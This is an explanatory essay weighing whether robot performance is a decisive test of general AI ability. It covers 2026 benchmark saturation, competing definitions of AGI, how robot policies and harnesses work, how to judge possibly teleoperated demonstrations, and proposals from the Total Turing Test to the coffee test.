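# Robot Performance as a Test of General AI Ability, and How to Judge Robot Demonstrations

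## The claim and the terms it depends on

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules that let anyone compare systems. Most well-known benchmarks consist of software tasks, such as mathematics problems, programming jobs and on-screen puzzles. During 2026 the best AI systems reached the top of several of these, including one whose makers had written that some of its problems might remain unsolved for decades. Senior figures at two large technology companies then announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, had arrived. Some people reply that the test that matters is physical and still to come. They think an AI system with human breadth should be able to operate a robot well enough to clear the table in a kitchen that is new to it.

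This reply combines three claims: that software tests no longer challenge AI systems, that physical tests still do, and that physical tests measure general ability. Any one of them can be false while the other two are true. If hard software tests remain, nobody needs a robot to find the limits of a model. If robots soon pass the physical tests too, those tests will be useful for only a few years. And robots might keep failing for reasons that have little to do with general ability, such as dropping a cup because of a worn gripper or a slow network connection. A hard task is a good test of an ability only if the difficulty comes from that ability. No AI system can predict next week's lottery numbers, for example, but that doesn't show a lack of intelligence.

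### Software benchmarks in 2026

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, became saturated quickly. Epoch built it in 2024 because older mathematics benchmarks no longer distinguished the leading models, which at first solved less than 2% of the new problems. In July 2025 Epoch added a harder part, Tier 4, on which the best score was about 5%. Scores on Tier 4 then rose to 83.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and, in September 2026, 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

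The scoring rule shows what such a number amounts to. As Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains, a model may reason and run code up to a fixed limit, then submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point or none. The tier has 43 problems, two of them public, which leaves 41 for the actual scoring. A model that misses a single one of those 41 gets 97.6%. Above that level there is no room left in which a better model could show that it is better. (Epoch had corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7 others in June 2026. Errors of this kind matter near the top of the scale, since a wrong answer in the key puts a ceiling on everybody's score.)

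ARC-AGI-3, launched by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, is a set of small turn-based games that require no advanced mathematics. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to discover both by acting. The foundation first tested the games on about 500 members of the public. People could solve all of them, and the foundation set the human baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished a level. Leading models had been scoring about 1%, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

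Astra's result on these games depends heavily on its harness, the software that connects a model to a task and determines what information the model receives and retains and what commands it can give. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. A harness fitted to OpenAI's own system also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted that the benchmark was "now saturated". Only the 99.9% score supports this claim, though both scores came from the same model. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that by December Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the fitted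 harness.

So some famous software tests certainly no longer challenge the leading systems, but on the evidence of 2026, others still did. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved mathematical problems, with a budget of $300 per problem and a computer program to check every proof. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. This test is arguably a poor measure of human breadth, since every living mathematician would also do badly on it. But there was also room for improvement in more ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer.

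However, AI systems soon score high on new tests. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in October. The best system, a harness built around Astra, answered nine correctly, and Astra by itself answered seven. Few software tests remain that an ordinary person passes and the best model fails, and ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be one.

### The "AGI era" and the meaning of AGI

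OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. Brockman told reporters at the briefing that AGI might turn out to date from about this time, and perhaps from this model, and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Slashdot, *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). It was Huang's second such declaration of the year. Both men had something to sell, as TechSpot pointed out about Huang in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (GPUs are the chips on which companies train and run AI models).

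Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. The complaint about definitions has some force, because the ones in use differ. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize defines it as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The research firm Forrester defines it as software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester concluded that Astra just about qualifies, while ARC Prize declined to call it AGI even though Astra had topped ARC Prize's own benchmark.

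How much a robot could prove depends on which definition is used. Read literally, OpenAI's definition includes physical tasks because plumbing is economically valuable work, and ARC Prize's includes them because folding a shirt is a skill that humans acquire. Forrester's definition does not require physical tasks, and others deliberately exclude them.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), was sceptical of Brockman's announcement and expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. But he also thought that the word "general" probably rules out any single test of AGI. If he is right, this counts against a robot test as much as against ARC-AGI-3, and physical tasks could supply only part of the evidence.

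Real-world tasks are not always physical, though the two are easily confused. ARC Prize conceded that its games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike the world outside them. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, likewise expected the model to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Neither point is specifically about robots. Running a small firm's accounts for a year is open-ended and can be done entirely on a computer, whereas stacking identical boxes is physical but closed-ended. Someone who wants a robot test because the real world is messy therefore has to show that the test includes that messiness.

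People find physical tasks easy, which is no longer true of the exhausted benchmarks. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI models for robots, counts making a peanut butter sandwich and washing the dishes among the exceptionally difficult problems in its field. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found that in November 2026 most tasks on real robots remained unsolved and the best systems were slow and expensive, though they had improved very quickly since September.

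Physical tests can become obsolete too. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson posted a "Humanoid Olympic Games", a series of household challenges, such as opening a door with a round knob or frying an egg, that he demonstrated himself. Holson had thought home robots were 15 years away. Robots beat the challenge within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

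### How a robot policy works

A robot has sensors, motors and a computer that connects them. The sensors usually include cameras and devices that measure the angle of each joint, and some grippers can also measure force or touch. The motors turn the joints. The policy is the program or model that converts what the robot senses into its next movements.

In symbols, the policy π receives at each step *t* an observation *o*ₜ (the camera image and joint angles at that moment) and an instruction *g*, and it returns an action:

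*a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *g*)

For an arm with a gripper, the action is often seven numbers. Three give the position the gripper should move to, three give its rotation, and one sets how far it should open. A simpler program, the motor controller, converts these into joint angles and electric currents, and makes its own small corrections hundreds of times a second. The arm moves, the sensors deliver a new observation *o*ₜ₊₁, and the policy computes the next action, in a cycle called the control loop.

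The loop lets a robot recover from mistakes. If a robot computed all its movements in advance from a single photograph and then nudged the mug it was reaching for, its fingers would close on empty air. With a loop, the next image shows the mug in its new place and the policy can aim again. How well this works depends on how often the loop runs, because objects can move while the policy computes. A mug sliding along a counter at 20 centimetres a second moves a metre if the policy takes five seconds to compute.

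Quite different things can serve as the policy. Suppose a robot arm has the simple task of moving a mug from a table to a shelf.

In teleoperation a person does it. The operator watches the arm directly or through its cameras and moves a hand-held controller, or a second arm of the same shape, and software turns those motions into targets for the gripper. The operator spots the mug, picks an angle for the grip, notices when the handle slips and tries again. All the judgement is human. If the mug reaches the shelf, the attempt has shown that the arm, the gripper and the motors are good enough for the task. It has shown nothing about whether an AI system could have directed them. (People can also step in for only part of a task, so human control comes in degrees.)

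A vision-language-action (VLA) model learns the task from robot data. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how Google researchers made the first one, RT-2, in 2023. They took a language model that could already process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, until it could turn a camera image and a written instruction into a position and rotation for the gripper. Given a picture of the table and the words "put the mug on the shelf", the model returns a small movement towards the mug. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the model returns another small movement, until the mug is on the shelf or the attempt has failed. The model never has to write out a plan, but it does need training data that prepares it for the scene, so it may fail with an unusual mug or a glass shelf. Speed was a problem from the start,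 as the largest version of RT-2 could issue only one to three commands a second, too few for much demanding work with objects.

A frontier language model, meaning a leading model such as Astra that was built for general use rather than only for robots, needs a harness to control the arm. Language models have been used in robotics since 2022, when Google's SayCan system used one to break a job into steps such as fetching a rag, but other software had to produce the movements. Astra can specify the gripper positions itself. For the mug, the harness sends the model a camera image, the current state of the arm and a list of permitted commands. The model estimates where the mug is and replies with commands, or a short program, to place the gripper above the mug, lower it, close it and lift. The harness carries these out and sends back a new image. If the mug has slipped, the model can detect this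 only from the new image, and it may then take several more seconds to compute a reply. Williams judges such pauses far too long for most robot work.

The harness determines what the model can see, do and remember, so any score partly reflects the harness's design, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), for example, language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice attempts per task and may keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It is then scored on ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. A harness that discarded the notes would make the test harder for the same models.

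### Why demonstrations carry so much weight

Anyone can test a claim about a chatbot by typing in a question, but hardly anyone can test a claim about a robot. Robots are expensive, many of the most advanced ones stay in their developers' laboratories, and outsiders mostly see them on video. A video of a robot moving a mug from a table to a shelf looks much the same whether software or a person in the next room is controlling it. An editor can also cut out a language model's long pauses and leave out failed attempts.

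Some of the most impressive demonstrations of humanoid robots have involved teleoperation, in which people control the robots from a distance, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Its example is a 2024 event where Tesla's Optimus robots tended bar. The hardware was capable of the task but the software wasn't, so Tesla apparently used teleoperation. The dances performed by the Chinese company Unitree's robots involved no teleoperation, but they are still weak evidence because most physical labour consists of handling objects, and a robot can dance without touching any.

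Some demonstrations show earlier attempts as well as the best result. When Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, had Astra paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, the published pictures showed five successive attempts, so viewers could see that the good painting was not the first. Mathematics has a similar reporting problem. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes but not its failures, which makes it impossible to calculate a success rate. A mathematician can still check a published proof line by line, however many attempts failed before it, but someone watching a clip of a robot depends on the developer to disclose who was controlling the arm and how many attempts failed.

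## The argument that physical tasks are the decisive test

The idea that a machine should prove its intelligence through physical tasks is decades older than GPT-6 Astra. The four most common proposals differ a good deal in how much a machine must do to pass and in what a judge can see.

### The proposed tests

Alan Turing's original test, from 1950, uses only text. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Harnad (1991), a cognitive scientist, objected in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* that people do far more than exchange messages, since they also recognise, handle and describe objects. He therefore proposed the Total Turing Test, in which the candidate is a robot. To pass, it must be able to do everything that real people can do among objects and other people, in a way that nobody can distinguish from a person's.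 It doesn't need the abilities of an Einstein, since nearly all people lack them.

Harnad insisted that the test cover everything a person can do, because a machine can too easily pass a partial test in the wrong way. He compared this to physics, where anyone can invent a law of motion that fits a few objects in a few situations, but most such laws fail elsewhere. Likewise, a program that stacks blocks in a toy world may use a method that would never work in a kitchen.

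Harnad also thought that language depends on a body. Someone who tries to learn a foreign language from a dictionary written entirely in that language finds only more unknown words in each definition. At least a few words have to connect to things the learner has seen or touched. Harnad found it hard to imagine a machine that could talk sensibly about objects without having encountered any. Language models make such a machine much easier to imagine. They learned mostly from text, and Zhang, Etesam and Lim (2025), in *React to This (RTT)*, write that machines have arguably passed the text version of the test already. Harnad's defenders can answer that the models depend on the contact with the world that the writers of the text had. That is probably true, but it means that a machine can evidently get much of this contact second-hand.

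A test as demanding as Harnad's may be useless in practice. The essay *Peeking behind the screen* compares such tests to testing people's strength with a 25-tonne rock. Anyone who lifted it would be strong, but nobody can, so the test can't separate strong people from weak ones. The essay raises this objection even against Turing's text version, arguing that only something with a human body and a human life could pass a rigorous one. Zhang and colleagues propose a version small enough to run. A judge interacts with a robot for one minute and then decides whether a person or a program was controlling it. The program passes if the judge takes it for a person. *AI or Human?* (2025) reports a similar experiment, in which people talked with a robot that could also move about and handle objects. A one-minute interaction can show that a robot reacts believably to people, but it can't show that the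 robot could do a day's housework.

The coffee test began as a prediction by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who told an interviewer that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". He reasoned that a person needs 10 or 20 years of life to learn what the job involves, such as walking through a house, opening doors, taking wrong turns and recognising a coffee machine. Charcoal Design's blog post *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) quotes the remark and replies that programmers can build in what a person has to learn. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for instance, beat Garry Kasparov without a lifetime of practice.

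Two years later, Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a post about an October 2009 workshop, described a test based on the remark. A robot starts at the door of an ordinary home whose owner has no connection with its developers. It has to knock or ring, explain itself, find the kitchen, find the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the owner's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The post argues on economic grounds that this tests generality. Engineers who only wanted coffee would save money by building a coffee machine into the robot, so having it use the home's equipment makes sense only if it can learn any such chore. But a company that wants publicity more than a product might still engineer a robot just to pass the coffee test. The economic argument is much stronger if the testers choose the chore after the developers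 have finished the robot.

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* calls the test "often attributed" to Wozniak. That caution is justified, although according to Assembly Magazine he did later challenge inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup of coffee.

In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Zador, Escola and colleagues, a group of neuroscientists and AI researchers, proposed an embodied Turing test that starts with animals. An artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. The paper calls for a series of such tests, progressing from worms and flies through fish and rodents to primates, with recordings of real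 animals as the standard of comparison. No system was close to passing in 2023. But the artificial animal may be a simulation, so a program could pass without a robot. This makes the test cheaper to run, but it also means the test gives poor support to the view that general AI ability can only be tested in the physical world.

Jim Fan, a director of AI at the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed the Physical Turing Test in a talk in May 2025. A machine passes if people can't tell whether it or a human did the job, according to the summary in Glasp's *The Physical Turing Test* (2025). Walturn's *The Quiet Revolution* retells Fan's example, in which someone comes home from a hackathon to a clean house and a cooked dinner and can't tell who did the work. The test is appealing because anyone could judge it. However, the person who comes home can't see how long the robot took or who was controlling it,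 so a teleoperated robot would pass. Fan's 2026 wording, "you cannot tell whether a human or a robot did the task" (quoted in Humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes*), has the same weakness.

### Tan and Jaiswal's argument

Why should a physical test outrank all the others? The most explicit answer comes from Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, a short position essay. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

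1. No test of AGI has general acceptance, so people have to judge for themselves whether a system has reached it.
2. Superhuman play at games such as chess doesn't convince them.
3. High scores on exams in many subjects don't convince them either.
4. Success on written tests of common sense would convince some people, but not enough.
5. Most experts would accept a system that learned and performed a wide range of everyday tasks in the real world over a long period.
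6. Such performance is therefore the most definitive sign of AGI.

Researchers still lack an accepted test for AGI in 2026, as they did in 2023. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, examined seven definitions of AGI and found fault with every one. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, an article that grew out of the 2009 workshop, thought human intelligence too varied for any comprehensive, fine-grained measure. But researchers haven't agreed on a robot test either, and some rival proposals involve no robot. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, for example, proposes having a machine do a skilled remote worker's job entirely through a computer.

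The premises about games and exams are partly reports of opinion, and opinion has changed. When Tan and Jaiswal wrote, few people claimed that AGI existed. By September 2026 Brockman and Huang did, based on a language model. Many others remain unconvinced, but Tan and Jaiswal explain such doubts by faults that have little to do with bodies. A chess program can only play chess, and the language models of 2023 made up facts and did poorly on questions of common sense. A broader and more reliable program could fix these faults without having a body.

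Their deeper doubt about written tests of common sense is that whoever writes the question decides which facts to mention, and so does part of the thinking for the machine. For example, whether someone may eat a certain banana depends on whose it is, whether that person has an allergy, whether the meal has begun and whether the banana is made of wax. In a real kitchen, nobody has picked out these facts in advance. The Foresight Institute's post includes the same observation about making coffee, that the robot has to find the problems as well as solve them. This is a good reason to distrust written questions, but a weaker reason to insist on a robot. A model that works from live video also gets a scene that nobody has summarised for it, although it can't touch the banana to check whether it is wax.

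Tan and Jaiswal believe that nothing less than long success in uncontrolled settings would fully convince "a majority of discerning AI researchers". They offer no survey to support this prediction, and the word "discerning" makes it hard to refute, since anyone convinced sooner can be called undiscerning. The prediction is still plausible. They point to young children, who know little but cope with the world for years without anyone having to reboot, retrain or redesign them.

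The conclusion then rests on elimination. Games, exams and written questions fall short, so performance in the real world must be the decisive test. This reasoning works only if the list of alternatives is complete, but the list omits long, open-ended computer work, such as bookkeeping, which also involves surprises, deadlines and irreversible mistakes.

Tan and Jaiswal also claim that AGI can't arise without a body. This is independent of the claim that a body is needed to demonstrate AGI. A model might learn everything from text and video and need a robot arm only for the test, or a robot might need years of physical experience to become intelligent and then prove its intelligence in writing. Their argument that AGI needs a body to arise is that even abstract planning depends on physical facts, since nobody can plan a route without knowing what fits under a low ceiling and how much weight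 a floor will bear. But people mostly learn how much weight a floor will bear by reading it on a sign. Tan and Jaiswal also count a virtual body in a virtual world as embodiment, whereas their demonstration has to happen in the real world.

Astra doesn't settle whether AGI needs a body. Vedder (2026), in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, writes that Astra's training included first-person video and data from teleoperated robots, and credits this training with Astra's ability to control robots on basic tasks without further preparation. Astra therefore learned to use a robot from records of other bodies in action. Someone who thinks AGI needs a body could count that training as embodiment, while someone who disagrees could cite it as evidence that AGI needs very little embodiment.

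Only the claim about demonstration matters for choosing a test, and convincing people is different from measuring an ability. Zhang and colleagues recall that in 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, convinced 33% of the judges at a Turing test that it was human. It had nothing like a teenager's intelligence. A robot's looks can also mislead people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose views Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises, treats a robot's appearance as a promise about what it can do, and warns builders against promising too much. Adams and colleagues caution that if researchers don't specify the agent, the task and the environment well, they may end up with a convincing demonstration that others can hardly repeat or compare with their own work.

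Tan and Jaiswal must therefore also assume that what convinces experts is a reliable sign of ability. This assumption holds if the experts have good reasons for being convinced. The reasons given are the special difficulties of the physical world, so the argument depends on what those difficulties are.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that many tasks people find hard are easy for machines, and vice versa. Computers surpassed the best human chess players in 1997, but Zador and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had yet built an effective system that could walk to a shelf, take down a chess set and lay out the pieces.

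Moravec explained this by evolution in a 1988 book that Zador and colleagues quote. He called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", and said it works only because much older skills of sensing and moving support it. Those skills evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and people underestimate them because they use them mostly without noticing.

Zador and colleagues concluded that most of the work towards general AI lies in matching the perception and movement of animals, after which the step to human intelligence would be considerably smaller. So far, progress has gone in the opposite order. AI models answered research-level mathematics questions before any robot could perceive and move as well as a squirrel. This fits the paradox very well, but it fits badly with the explanation that abstract thought is supported by these older skills. Abstract thought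 has turned out to work in machines that lack them, although these machines did learn from the writings of people who have them.

Goldfeder and colleagues take the paradox as evidence that human intelligence is specialised. Humans walk and grasp with ease because their survival depended on it, but even the world's best chess player is poor by a computer's standards. People call their intelligence general, they argue, only because they can't see their own blind spots. If so, a kitchen test would measure how closely a machine matches the human speciality, which would be useful to know but would say little about generality. Still, they credit the coffee test with drawing attention to how well people adapt to places they have never seen, and they would like AI researchers to pursue adaptability instead of generality.

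A version of the paradox also holds within robotics, where being physical is evidently not enough to make a task hard. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at a San Francisco conference in December 2025 saw the real advance in mundane tasks such as opening a door or climbing stairs, not in physical agility. A robot doing a backflip on a flat floor has to control its own body, whose weight and joints its engineers know exactly. When it opens a door, the handle, the spring and the door's weight may all be new to it.

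### Why physical tasks are hard

Tan and Jaiswal describe the real world as random, changing, uncontrollable and unrepeatable, among other things. These features are a reason to test general ability with robots only if software tasks lack them and handling them requires that ability.

Contact is the most purely physical of the difficulties. A robot holding an egg can break it by squeezing slightly too hard, and a camera hardly shows the difference in force. According to *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026), the human hand can move in roughly two dozen independent ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands can move in 27, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into one fingertip, but these sensors don't survive heavy use, and no robot hand matches the human hand's combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. A robot may therefore break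 the egg because of the limits of its hand. Some difficulties also depend on the choice of body. A wheeled robot can carry more than a legged one and rarely falls over, but it can't climb stairs. Newman thinks control may be as hard as construction, since folding a shirt or flipping an omelette takes both a planned sequence of movements and an instant reaction when the material shifts.

Physical tasks also test speed, because the world keeps changing while a robot decides what to do. A chess program can spend a minute choosing a move without the position changing, but food on a hot stove can burn in that time. Software tasks can test speed too, since video games and financial markets also change in real time.

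Many physical errors are irreversible. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, but nobody can unbreak a cup. For long tasks this matters a great deal. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that the robot succeeds at each with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that any failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then

*P* = *p*ⁿ

With 30 steps and a success rate of 98% per step, *P* is about 0.55, so a robot that seldom fails at any single step still ruins almost half its cups of coffee. If it can notice and repair half of its mistakes, the failure rate per step falls to 1% and *P* rises to about 0.74. Noticing that something has gone wrong and finding a way round it is much closer to general ability than a steady grip is. (Some errors on a computer are irreversible too, as anyone knows who has sent an email to the wrong person.)

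Variation makes a better case for robot tests. Developers could store a description of every coffee machine ever sold, as the Foresight Institute's post concedes, but they could hardly program the movements for every combination of machine, worktop, cupboard and coffee tin. Adams and colleagues likewise required that any environment for testing AGI prevent the system from relying on a fixed library of objects and events. Several of Newman's challenges involve this kind of variation. A robot has to pick out one object from a crowded scene, clear a path to the spice bottle at the back of a shelf and change its plan when a bolt sticks or a child runs into the kitchen. It also needs context, such as how the household likes its meals, or whether an unsteady nursing home resident always walks that way or is about to stumble.

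These challenges require judgement, so failing at them would be some evidence about general ability. But Newman also observes that language models are making great progress in reasoning, planning and common sense, and that AI systems often fail at office work because they lack context. So the more specific to robots an item on his list is, the less it bears on general ability, with purely physical items such as durable fingertips bearing on it least.

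Physical tasks also have no answer key to memorise. An exam's questions and answers may be in a language model's training data, but no website lists the movements that will open a stranger's sticky drawer. This advantage depends on keeping the test secret, because developers who know the room and the objects in advance can build a copy and practise in it.

### The reply from scarce data

Perhaps robots do badly mainly because they have had so little data to learn from. Language models learned from the enormous amount of text on the web, but nobody had been recording the joint angles and grip forces of people washing dishes. According to Glasp's summary of Fan's account, developers can't find robot joint control signals online and have to collect them by hand, which is slow and expensive.

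Scarce data might explain part of Moravec's paradox without appealing to evolution. People write at length about things they find difficult, such as mathematics, but almost never about how to hold a cup. Scarce data can't explain chess, though, which computers mastered without data from the web.

Vedder calls robotics "science rich and data poor" and expects it to follow the path of language models. Researchers first trained those models to imitate large amounts of raw web text. They then added smaller sets of carefully chosen examples, and later turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Vedder thinks robotics is still at the imitation stage. Laboratories train policies on human demonstrations and have people correct the mistakes, but people can't do this for every new task until the robot is reliable. Vedder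 therefore thinks the last big research problem is making reinforcement learning work for robots. He is confident that the winning method will copy real scenes into a conventional physics simulator, let the policy practise there and then transfer it back to a real robot.

One result from Nvidia suggests that the shortage of robot data may be less severe than it looks. Its EgoScale project began with 20,000 hours of video of people and no robot data, according to Humanoid.guide. Another 50 hours of recordings from gloves and 4 hours of teleoperation were enough for a robot to sort cards and handle syringes. Those two skills fall far short of showing that a robot could work in a stranger's kitchen, but 4 hours is very little robot data to learn them from.

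Others in the field doubt parts of Vedder's plan. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence, in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, argue that simulated data alone can't prepare a model for the complexities of physical environments, and that real-world use exposes weaknesses that benchmarks miss. Li, Li and Casado (2026), in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*, share Vedder's hopes for simulation but discuss why robots may need a fundamentally different kind of training from language models. Brooks's objection concerns reliability. According to Wladawsky-Berger's summary, he estimates that a robot technology takes more than ten years of steady improvement to go from a laboratory demonstration to working 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each further nine. A household robot that does 100 jobs a day would fail about once every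 ten days at 99.9%, and about once every 100 days at 99.99%. This rule comes from the era before robots learned from large amounts of data, and language models have improved faster than many people forecast. The rule still implies that a robot could look generally capable years before people would trust it to work unsupervised around fragile objects.

If Vedder is right, a robot's failure in a kitchen today shows mainly that nobody has trained it for kitchens, and robots will score near the maximum on physical tests once the data arrive. Defenders of the tests can reply that needing so much data is itself a lack of general ability. The guess in the Foresight Institute's post is that a ten-year-old could make coffee in the vast majority of homes after a week of instruction and practice, and learning from 20,000 hours of video looks slow by comparison. But a ten-year-old has been awake for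 about 45,000 hours and has spent most of them looking at and handling things. Wozniak had this in mind when he said that making coffee takes 10 or 20 years to learn. A fairer comparison would start after that general education. It would put the child and the robot in a house new to both, with equipment neither has used, and give each the same few hours of practice. Earlier training would still help both, but having practiced in many other kitchens would help the robot less.

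## The argument that general ability needs no body

Many researchers would see no need to put a robot in that house, because their definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks. Several older descriptions of an intelligent machine included them. According to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), an overview from an AI research institute, lists two similar proposals that came later. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, wanted machines to do the jobs people are employed to do. Ben Goertzel wanted a robot to enrol at a university, take classes like everyone else and earn a degree.

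### What the definitions say

Suppose a system does all desk work superbly. It keeps accounts, writes software, drafts contracts and learns a new office job as quickly as a good recruit. But when its owners connect it to a robot, it can't load a dishwasher. Whether this system is AGI depends on whose definition one uses.

Two of the most detailed definitions of AGI come from research papers. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, ranks AI systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a system with a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability, such as reasoning, memory and vision, and adds up the results to a score between 0% and 100%. OpenAI's definition is in its charter, which dates from 2018 according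 to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped to coin the term AGI, explained his definition in the company's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). His co-founder Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, gave his in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*.

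| Definition | Phrase that decides the case | Is the desk system AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Physical ability is not "a necessary prerequisite" | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | "the capabilities of the mind rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors" | Yes, if it scores 100% |
| OpenAI | "most economically valuable work" | Depends on the share of desk work in the economy |
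| Legg | "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do" | Yes, unless its failure with the dishwasher is a cognitive one |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | "I'd add in physical intelligence" | No |

Morris and colleagues observe that most definitions concentrate on cognitive tasks and that machines lag behind in physical ones. That lag is a poor reason to leave physical tasks out, since a measure of generality should include what a system does badly. Hendrycks and colleagues have a better reason. They want to measure a mind, and a weak gripper, like short sight, is not a defect of the mind. Even so, some of their tests come close to the physical world. In one, the system has to spot implausible events in short videos, which takes a sense of how objects behave. The desk system would have to recognise that a glass balanced on a fork will fall, but it wouldn't have to move the glass. In another,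 it has to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform people at "most" economically valuable work. Whether desk work alone is enough depends on its share of economic value. If pay is the measure of value, a system that outperforms people only at desk work, but at all of it, would meet the definition if desk work earned 60% of all pay and fail if it earned 40%. The charter doesn't say how to measure the share. Morris and colleagues guessed that OpenAI didn't have physical work in mind, because the company had closed its robotics division in 2021. OpenAI now has people working on robotics again, so the closure no longer supports that guess.

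OpenAI's charter also requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, notes that the family based on human mental tests doesn't specify whether performing tasks on request is enough. An AI limited to desk work that acted only when prompted might therefore meet the definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues but not OpenAI's.

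Hassabis has described AGI in different ways, and this affects his forecasts. In January 2026 he said it should have all human cognitive capabilities, up to the creativity of Einstein and Mozart, and physical intelligence at the level of elite athletes. He thought it was five to ten years away. Later that year he described AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and expected it within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. If the later forecast is about cognition alone, the shorter timeline may partly reflect the narrower definition rather than faster progress.

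### Paralysis, animals and borrowed hands

People can define AGI however they like, so none of this settles whether it should require physical ability. People with severe paralysis are the most obvious evidence that it shouldn't. The physicist Stephen Hawking kept working for decades after he lost the use of his hands. He couldn't have loaded a dishwasher, but nobody thinks this made his intelligence less general.

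One reply is that Hawking was 21 when doctors diagnosed his illness, so he had already learned about the world through a working body. Even people who have never been able to walk or use their hands can usually see, hear and feel, and they grow up among others who respond to them. Morris and colleagues allow that machines, too, might need a body to build up the knowledge that some cognitive tasks require. But this is a point about how intelligence develops. Someone who accepts it has a reason to give an AI system rich experience during training, and can still test the finished system without a body.

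The cause of the failure is more informative. Hawking couldn't load a dishwasher because his illness had cut the connection between his brain and his muscles, but the desk system fails even with a working robot to control. It is more like a healthy adult who has watched people load dishwashers for years and still can't do it. Most observers would suspect that such a person had failed to understand something.

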